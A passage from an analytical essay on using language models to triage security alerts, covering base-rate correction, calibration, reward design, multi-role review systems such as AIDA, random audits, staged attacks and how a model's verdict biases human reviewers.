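corrected odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × (1 / 99) / (1 / 1) ≈ 0.0043

The corrected probability is about 0.4%. The correction changes the prior from even odds to 1 in 100 and leaves the evidence in the alert unchanged.

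The correction can instead be built into the cutoff by calculating which uncorrected score corresponds to the closing threshold. The table shows the results for the invented firm's threshold of 0.05%.

| Stream | Base rate | A score of 30% becomes | Close if the uncorrected score is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented firm, common class | 0.01% | 0.004% | 83% |
| Stream in the example | 1% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
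| Invented firm, rare class | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

Any single cutoff would work badly for at least one of the three streams. The usual 50% cutoff would close nearly all the rare-class alerts that deserve attention, while a 1.9% cutoff would send analysts an enormous number of harmless common-class alerts.

Researchers can mistake the effect of a better cutoff for an improvement in the model. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) gives an example from diabetes prediction, where the share of positive cases rose from 21% in the training data to about 50% in the test data. With the cutoff fixed at 50%, adding a language model's knowledge as a prior seemed to improve the F1 score by 0.089. Lowering the original model's cutoff to 25% improved it by 0.166. A firm that compares prompts with and without a stated base rate should choose the best cutoff for each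 before deciding which is better.

### When the base rate is unknown

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method from the same 2002 work for estimating the new base rate from unlabelled cases. The method starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate. It then repeats the correction with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), a later version adds a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta prior to more than two classes. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) applies a similar method continuously as new cases arrive.

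These methods need accurate probabilities from the classifier. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the original method is guaranteed to find the true shares only if the classifier is completely calibrated. This makes it a poor way to estimate the base rate of very rare attacks. The invented firm's common class has a base rate of 0.01%, so an average error of 0.01 percentage points in the scores would be as large as the base rate.

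A further difficulty is that a general-purpose language model has no training base rate for the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes an "implicit prior", the average probability that the model assigns to each class over a sample of cases. The paper tests this on Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options and gives a probability for each. The correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, where the error was highest, but had no clear effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more. The correction also could not raise the probability of an answer to which Jev had given zero.

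An implicit prior depends on both the model and the prompt. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the share of the same group of people whom models rated as depressed varied by 100 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. A firm that changes its model, instructions or log format therefore has to measure the implicit prior again.

A more thorough separation has the language model read the evidence and ordinary software do the rest of the calculation. *MoBayes* (2026) does this for medical diagnosis, using tables of how often each disease causes each symptom. It performed almost equally well on common and rare diseases when a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, read the symptoms. The larger GPT-5.4, working alone, did much worse on the rare ones. *MoBayes* attributes this to GPT-5.4's training text, which mentions common diseases more often.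 Triage has no comparable tables of how often intrusions produce each feature of an alert, though a firm could build rough ones for a few features, such as a change record or a temporary folder.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) also updates probabilities outside the model. It reports that GPT-4o was 96% confident that health strongly predicts lifespan, but only 51% confident after reading 25 facts for the claim and 25 against it. The external calculation gave 74%. If the two sets of facts were equally strong, the odds form of Bayes' rule would leave the probability at 96%, so even the external result depends on how the software interprets mixed evidence.

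A firm that states the base rate in the prompt and also corrects the score for it counts the base rate twice. Fields such as the confirmed-threat percentage in CrowdStrike's records can cause the same problem, so the firm should either remove them from the model's input or measure the model's implicit prior with them included.

### When attacks start to look different

Prior-shift correction fails when attackers change how their attacks look, because the evidence behind a model's score then no longer means the same thing. At the invented firm, 60% of malicious tasks and 3% of benign ones run from a temporary folder. A task that runs from anywhere else is therefore less suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.97, or about 0.41. In a class with a base rate of 0.08%, such a task has a 0.033% chance of being malicious, so the firm should close the alert.

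Suppose that intruders learn to avoid temporary folders, and only 5% of their tasks run from one. For tasks that run elsewhere, the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.97, or about 0.98, and the probability rises to 0.078%. The firm should now escalate these alerts, but a model trained on the old attacks will still apply a ratio of 0.41. Correcting the base rate would not fix this error, because attacks are as common as before.

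Missing information can have a similar effect. In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trained models on three databases of US mass shootings to recognise the deadliest incidents, then tested them on a fourth. The models had found 68–89% of these incidents in the original databases but only 20% in the new one, which lacked five of the fields they had used. Correcting for the true share of such incidents in the new database did not help, unsurprisingly, since they were much rarer there and the correction would lower their scores further. In a more informative experiment, they removed the same five fields from the original databases, and the models then found none of the deadliest incidents. The same could happen in triage when a group of servers stops sending one kind of log.

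### CrowdStrike's trained system

Training on local labels lets a model learn both the base rate and what attacks look like. Khanna and colleagues had far more labelled data than most firms have. They trained on 388,336 detections from eight weeks, set their cutoffs on 59,162 from the next two weeks and tested on 42,686 from the week after.

Khanna and colleagues began by using software to search for better prompts. With accuracy as its only goal, the search produced a prompt that was 87.5% accurate but relied on fixed rules, such as calling a detection benign if the file's prevalence score was at least 70. They rejected it because such rules are brittle and don't help analysts. The prevalence rule would also have helped intruders who live off the land, since they use programs that are already on nearly every machine. A prompt that encouraged broader reasoning was only 72.0% accurate.

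They then trained Nemotron Nano on its own successful explanations and rewarded it for correct verdicts. This made it more accurate but left no usable probability, because the model's reasoning had already determined the answer before it wrote the verdict. They therefore trained a second copy, the calibrator, to read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate how likely the verdict was to be correct. Without this training, the calibrator gave almost the same confidence every time, and the system could not identify any alerts that were safe to close.

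The calibrator was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts, so its scores are calibrated as if half of all verdicts were wrong. This does no harm in CrowdStrike's system, which uses the scores only to rank verdicts and sets its cutoffs on real detections. But the scores would need to be corrected before anyone could read them as probabilities. If 82.6% of verdicts are correct, as in the test week, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of about 83% that the verdict is correct.

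Analysts told the researchers they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. The researchers set the cutoff to reach 98% on the validation data, then applied it unchanged to the test week.

| Closing at the strictest cutoff | Benign share of closed alerts, validation | Same, test | Benign alerts closed, validation | Same, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model with calibrator | 98.0% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
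| Model trained to give only a label | 98.9% | 98.3% | 7.2% | 21.8% |

In the test week, 9.2% of the alerts that the full system closed were malicious, more than four times the share analysts had accepted. The simpler model closed about a third as many benign alerts but met its target almost exactly.

A change in base rate can't fully explain the fall. If only the mix of alerts had changed, each system would have closed the same share of benign alerts in both periods, but one system's share fell and the other's tripled. The alerts themselves must have changed, so prior-shift correction would not have fully restored the 98%. Khanna and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier's lower accuracy on the test data and recommend regular recalibration.

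We can also estimate how these systems would perform where attacks are less common. About 61% of the test detections were malicious, judging by the sample used to compare general-purpose models. On that assumption, the full system closed about 4.2% of malicious alerts and the simpler system about 0.24%. If the same rates held in the invented firm's rare class, the full system would save about $25,000 of analyst time a year but lose $84,000 to missed attacks. The simpler system would save $8,500 and lose about $4,800. The full system would therefore be the worse choice for this firm, although it looks much better on CrowdStrike's measure.

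The invented firm couldn't train either system on 40 attack alerts a year. Iqbal and colleagues found that the number of labels needed varies widely with the task. A conventional text classifier overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on recognising requests to a home assistant, but it never clearly overtook Jev on another set of requests. Small firms may therefore have to use their labels to calibrate an existing model and leave the training to vendors with more data.

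### How a reward can set the lean

Training can also change a model's closing threshold without anyone choosing one. In Canale's experiments, each verdict earned the following reward, not counting a bonus for citing the right events and a penalty for inventing events.

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
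| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |

If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, the average rewards for closing and reviewing are:

closing = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

reviewing = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing has the higher expected reward when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, which is whenever p is below 0.4. A model that learned to maximise this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. The rewards imply a threshold 800 times the invented firm's, even though they penalise closing an attack and give credit for sending one to review.

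Canale applied this reward to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after training it on labelled examples. He left ten types of attack out of the training data and tested the model on 83 alerts from unfamiliar types, 170 from familiar ones and 159 false positives.

| Training | Unfamiliar attacks closed | Familiar attacks closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, one pass | 36% | 11% | 89% |
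| Labelled examples, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One pass, then rewards (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |

After every run with rewards, the model closed more alerts of all three kinds than it had before. After a second pass through the labelled examples instead, it closed fewer attack alerts and as many false positives as before. Most of the unfamiliar attack alerts (56 of 83) were of one type, in which someone used emergency access when there was no emergency, so the results are better evidence about that attack than about unfamiliar attacks in general. That attack closely resembles legitimate administration, which makes it a good test of whether a model accepts innocent explanations too readily.

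The reward could explain these closures, but Canale presents this only as a hypothesis. He couldn't check what probability the model assigned to each attack, because every trained version gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. The model had learned this from the labelled examples, which all used that figure.

He also tested the explanation by making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point from 40% to about 15%. Closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The training method may partly explain these results. It generates eight answers to each alert and rewards each one relative to the others, adjusted for how much the eight rewards vary. If each answer is either a closure or a review, the adjustment cancels out the larger penalty. In each run, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups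 of answers differed enough in reward to teach the model anything.

This reward doesn't always seem to make a model close more alerts. When Canale's training data included every type of attack, the same reward reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. He suggests that the reward may move models towards a particular closure rate, whether they start above or below it, but says that his runs don't establish this.

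For the reward to match the invented firm's threshold, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be nearly 2,000 times the reward for closing a false positive. Canale's results give little reason to expect such a penalty to work as intended. Training the model for accuracy and applying the threshold afterwards would be simpler, but the threshold can't separate alerts if the model always states a confidence of 0.9. Canale proposes calculating the confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on alerts kept out of training. He hasn't tested this, and CrowdStrike's experience suggests it could fail for a model that reasons before answering.

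## What should be required before an alert is closed

Few triage models produce scores calibrated well enough for a firm to close every alert whose probability of malice falls below its threshold, so designers have looked for other safeguards. Two recent systems don't change the prior but make closing an alert harder than escalating it. AIDA requires more evidence to close an alert, while Canale's pipeline limits which alerts the model may close.

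### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after finding that GPT-4.1 often closed attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. In AIDA, three language-model roles and one ordinary program share an investigation record that they can add to but not alter.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and notes whether each one found records, found nothing or failed. The Strategist then has to propose a verdict and cite the records that support it.
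2. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
3. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or names the missing evidence and starts another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence that positively explains the activity as benign or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping. Under its instructions, failing to find other suspicious events isn't sufficient by itself.

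In one harmless case, a user logged in to a mail account seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating because the logins looked automated. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and come from the same internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge closed the alert.

The verdict was right, but an intruder with a stolen password and a foothold inside the network could leave the same seven records. The Judge relied on the completeness of the search, and nobody confirmed that a mail program was responsible. Closing a scheduled-task alert because the logs show nothing else wrong would be equivalent. A confirmed change record would be much stronger evidence.

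### Where AIDA's improvement came from

On ALERT-BENCH's 1,247 alerts, AIDA had a miss rate of 3.1%, compared with 40.4% for the best standard approach. It escalated 18.4% of alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert.

In this test, the Adversary and the Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist would have missed. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposed verdicts, all of them proposals to escalate harmless alerts. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never asked for more evidence. The low miss rate must therefore come from the Strategist's part of the work.

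A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports this. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system, with less than a fifth of the text. It is instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, to try other searches when the first ones find little, and to recognize that an alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack. No test removed these instructions, so we can't tell how much they contributed, but a firm might get most of AIDA's benefit from a better prompt.

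The headline result also comes from the scenario used to design AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues studied failures on these 1,247 alerts, adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 others from the same scenario, and then tested AIDA on the original alerts. The advice about an alert's own content suits this scenario especially well, because 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from someone probing a website. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two that involved privilege escalation.

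In a test on a second scenario from the same collection, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and needlessly escalated two of 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but with so few attacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Detection also varied by model. With the same roles and rules, Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% of attack alerts in the 300-alert test and Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%.

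### The same rule in two classes

If AIDA's error rates held at the invented firm, a closure by AIDA would be strong evidence that an alert was benign, but not always strong enough to justify closing it. AIDA closed 3.1% of attack alerts and 98.8% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. In the rare class, a closure would lower the probability of malice from 2.5% to 0.08%, which is still above the 0.05% threshold.

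| Invented firm, total cost per year | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Close everything | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Escalate everything | $40,000 | $30 million |
| Close only what AIDA would close | $64,000 | $0.57 million |

In the rare class, the firm would do better to send every alert to an analyst than to rely on AIDA. AIDA's miss rate would have to fall below about 1.9% to justify closing these alerts. Closing only tasks with a confirmed change record would cost about $23,300.

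AIDA would be far more valuable in the common class, where the alternative is to close nearly everything unread. This is perhaps the reverse of what a cautious manager would expect, since the common class is where closing an alert looks safest. (These sums use rates that AIDA achieved mostly on website probes, so the comparison between classes is more reliable than the dollar amounts.)

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

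Canale's complete pipeline relies less on the model's judgement. Conventional software gives each account and device a risk score, and passes part of that score on to linked accounts and devices. A fixed policy then divides the alerts:

- Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts.
- So does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more.
- Gemini 4 reviews the rest, and can close an alert only if it calls it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

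| What reviews the remaining alerts | Attacks kept | False positives a day | Attacks lost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 61% | 17.8 | none |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 60% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small local model, one training pass | 54% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small local model, two training passes | 61% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 on three fresh worlds | 57% | 5.8 | 4 |

All rows but the last come from the same three simulated worlds. The software detected 127 of the 209 attacks in those worlds, and 102 of those 127 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decision. It lost none of them, but this is weak evidence of safety because its true loss rate could still have been as high as about 12%.

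Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. It missed no attacks because each attack also had another alert that stayed open, usually on a linked account or device. For the same reason, an attacker who supplied cover stories and could retry them failed to hide any of seven attacks. If an intrusion raised only one alert, closing it would leave no other alert to reveal the attack.

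Better detection also accounts for much of the improvement. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it followed a simpler detection stage and 67% when it followed this one, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. The limits on what the model could close kept four attacks from being dismissed across the three worlds, but added 2.5 false positives a day.

Detection was also the weak point on unfamiliar attacks. The pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned its rules for, but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of types held out from tuning. The model had closed none of the other 67, which were missed before any closing rule could apply.

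Gemini 4 removed 12 false positives a day, which would save the invented firm $1,200 a day in analyst time. One additional lost attack would cancel about 167 days of those savings. Whether the model is worth using therefore depends on the rate of lost attacks, which three short simulations can't measure precisely.

Some commercial products offer a simpler limit, which is to let customers turn on automatic closing only for selected classes of incident. MaxPatrol O2, a Russian triage product that closes 68% of incidents automatically, has this option, according to CNews' *Каскад ИИ-моделей MaxPatrol O2 закрывает две трети инцидентов без участия человека* (2026). The limit works well if the customer knows the base rate in each class and an intruder can't easily change the facts that determine an incident's class.

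### Random audits of closed alerts

A firm can check its closures by having analysts investigate a random sample of them. Suppose that a share r of closed alerts are really attacks. The chance that n audits find none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

A clean sample of 100 closures therefore shows only that fewer than about 3% are attacks. To show that the rate is below the invented firm's threshold of 0.05%, analysts would need about 6,000 clean audits, at a cost of $600,000. The audits alone would exceed the 5,000 investigations a year that analysts were assumed to have time for.

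Even a safe class would often fail this test. If the invented firm closed its whole common class, 0.01% of the closures would be attacks, a fifth of the 0.05% threshold. A sample of 6,000 would have a 45% chance of containing at least one attack. Finding one raises the upper bound to about 4.7 / n, or 0.08%. To bring the bound below the threshold, the firm would need about 9,500 audits in total with no more than one attack.

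In the rare class, collecting 6,000 closures would take too long. If the firm closed only tasks with a confirmed change record, it would close about 371 a year and need 16 years. Auditing every closure would also take as much work as escalating every alert.

Stratified audits divide closures into groups and sample some more heavily than others, which makes better use of the same audit time. If the invented firm closed its entire common class, 1,000 random audits would find 0.1 attacks on average, while 1,000 audits of tasks that run from temporary folders would find two. Other groups worth sampling heavily are closures on domain controllers and closures that relied on text the task's creator could have written. Matt Bromiley, a security instructor quoted in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), recommends "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

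To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the firm has to weight each group by its size:

missed attacks = sum over groups of (closed alerts × attacks found / alerts audited)

If the firm audited 1,000 of the 291,000 tasks outside temporary folders and found one attack, it would estimate 291 missed attacks in that group. An estimate based on a single case is very rough, so the firm should treat it as a reason to audit more of the group. The firm should also audit some closures at random in every group, since intruders could otherwise learn which closures nobody checks.

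### Planted attacks

A firm can measure its miss rate much more cheaply by staging harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many the system closes. The 3 / n rule then applies to the miss rate instead of the share of closures that are attacks. At the invented firm, a system with AIDA's closing rate for benign alerts needs a miss rate below 1.9% in the rare class. About 155 staged attacks with no misses would demonstrate this. Investigating them would cost $15,500 in analyst time, and staging them would add to that.

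The firm must remove these tests from its records before it counts base rates. Otherwise, the rare class would appear to have 165 attacks in 555 alerts, or 30%, and a model using that figure would greatly overestimate the chance that an alert is an attack.

Canale suggests running the same synthetic attacks every night as a regression test. This could quickly reveal that a server had stopped sending logs or that a new version of the model had started closing more alerts. But synthetic attacks test only the methods that the testers thought of. A firm that staged only the types its rules already covered might measure Canale's 88% and never learn of the 17%. Random audits are expensive, but they can find an attack that nobody anticipated, provided it raised an alert.

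### Is a reviewer who sees the verdict an independent check?

An audit also depends on the auditor recognising the attack. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how a model's verdict affects that ability. Microsoft, which sells the agent, recruited 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each. Some saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and others did not.

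The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by changing the verdict on malicious emails to "non-malicious" and adding a plausible justification. The analysts who saw verdicts were told that 95% of the agent's "non-malicious" verdicts were correct.

| | Saw the agent's verdict | Worked without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email that the agent called non-malicious: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
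| Benign email that the agent called non-malicious: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Benign email that the agent called malicious: analyst was also wrong | 54% | 48% |

In one trial, a wrong "non-malicious" verdict made analysts about 2.7 times as likely to miss an attack. Antipov's October 2026 article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, opens with a rounded version of this figure, probably from the same trial.

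For emails the agent called non-malicious, the signal-detection formulas from the section on models' lean give a d′ of about 1.2 for analysts who saw the verdict and 1.3 for those who didn't. The criterion rose from −0.3 without the verdict to 0.5 with it. The verdict barely affected the analysts' ability to tell attacks from harmless emails, but it made them much more willing to accept the benign explanation. Some of that shift was reasonable, given what they knew about the agent's accuracy.

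It is not reasonable in an audit, whose purpose is to measure that accuracy. If the same rates applied to the invented firm's alerts, an auditor who could see the verdict would recognise 54% of wrongly closed attacks, compared with 83% for one who couldn't. Showing that fewer than 0.05% of closures are attacks would then take about 11,100 audits that find no attack if the verdict is visible, or 7,200 if it is hidden. Auditors should therefore see the alert and the logs, but not the verdict or the model's reasons, until they have recorded their own judgement. Including some escalated alerts would keep them from assuming that every alert had been closed.

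Bono argues instead that the agent should close emails it judges "non-malicious" on its own, because analysts usually agree with that verdict and gain little by reviewing them. This follows if the only alternative is a review with the verdict displayed. But analysts who worked without the verdict caught most of the attacks that the agent's false verdicts would have hidden. In the scenario where the agent made mistakes, 70% of attacks were caught when it closed emails alone, compared with 79% when analysts worked without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe.

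Analysts seem more willing to challenge a model when it calls activity malicious than when it calls it benign. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre, where the assistant and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one case, the assistant had misread a reference link in the alert's documentation as evidence of malware. The paper treats analysts' correction of another error, an indicator the assistant had invented, as a sign that they stayed vigilant. But none of the seven disagreements shows an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had called benign. Chowdhury and Tanvir note that little research examines how such signals affect escalation, especially when one error costs more than the other.

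AIDA's Adversary has the same problem, since it also sees the proposed verdict. In the main test, the Adversary and the Judge let all seven wrong closures stand. In the second scenario, one attack was missed because all three roles agreed on a verdict based on the same incomplete evidence. Separate roles help less when they use the same model and records and react to the same verdict.

High agreement between a model and its reviewers is therefore hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that Stellar Cyber's triage software closed 8,047 tickets in customer trials, 64% of its verdicts, and that people agreed with it 99.7% of the time. That leaves about 38 disagreements across all verdicts. If all 38 were attacks that the software had closed, attacks would make up about 0.5% of the closures, nine times the invented firm's threshold. If none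 were, the figure could be zero, or it could be higher because reviewers accepted the software's mistakes. The Russian product's claim of more than 98% agreement is weaker evidence still because, according to CNews, the comparison was with another service from the same company that already uses the product's technology.

### Will strict rules bring back the backlog?

Antipov cites a survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unhandled. If a strict rule sends most alerts back to analysts, the queue will grow until people ignore it again. An alert that nobody reads is in effect closed without any evidence, so the rule could easily make the team less safe.

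Whether this happens depends on how often the rule escalates harmless alerts, which varies enormously between systems with similar miss rates. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 1.2% of benign ones. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed 2.9% of attacks but raised false alarms on 27% of harmless cases. With 3,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, AIDA's rate would produce about 35 needless escalations and the other agent's about 800. The surveyed teams handle about 1,100 alerts a day, so the first number is easy to absorb and the second would take up most of their time. (The harmless cases in *SIR-Bench* may also be harder to clear.)

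The objection therefore holds for rules that achieve a low miss rate by leaving alerts open, but not for rules that make the system look for better evidence. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The software did most of the extra work, and it costs far less than an analyst.

However, software can find only evidence that exists. Antipov points out that administrators in many companies install programs without an approved request, so a triage system has nothing to compare a suspicious change against. It will then either alert people constantly or eventually mistake an attack for routine work.

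The invented firm's rule for its rare class depends heavily on such records. When 95% of benign tasks have a confirmed change record, analysts review about 29 alerts a year. If only half did, analysts would review about 205, and the total annual cost would rise from $23,300 to $40,900, slightly more than the cost of escalating everything. In that case, getting administrators to record their changes would be worth up to $17,600 a year to the firm, even without a better model.
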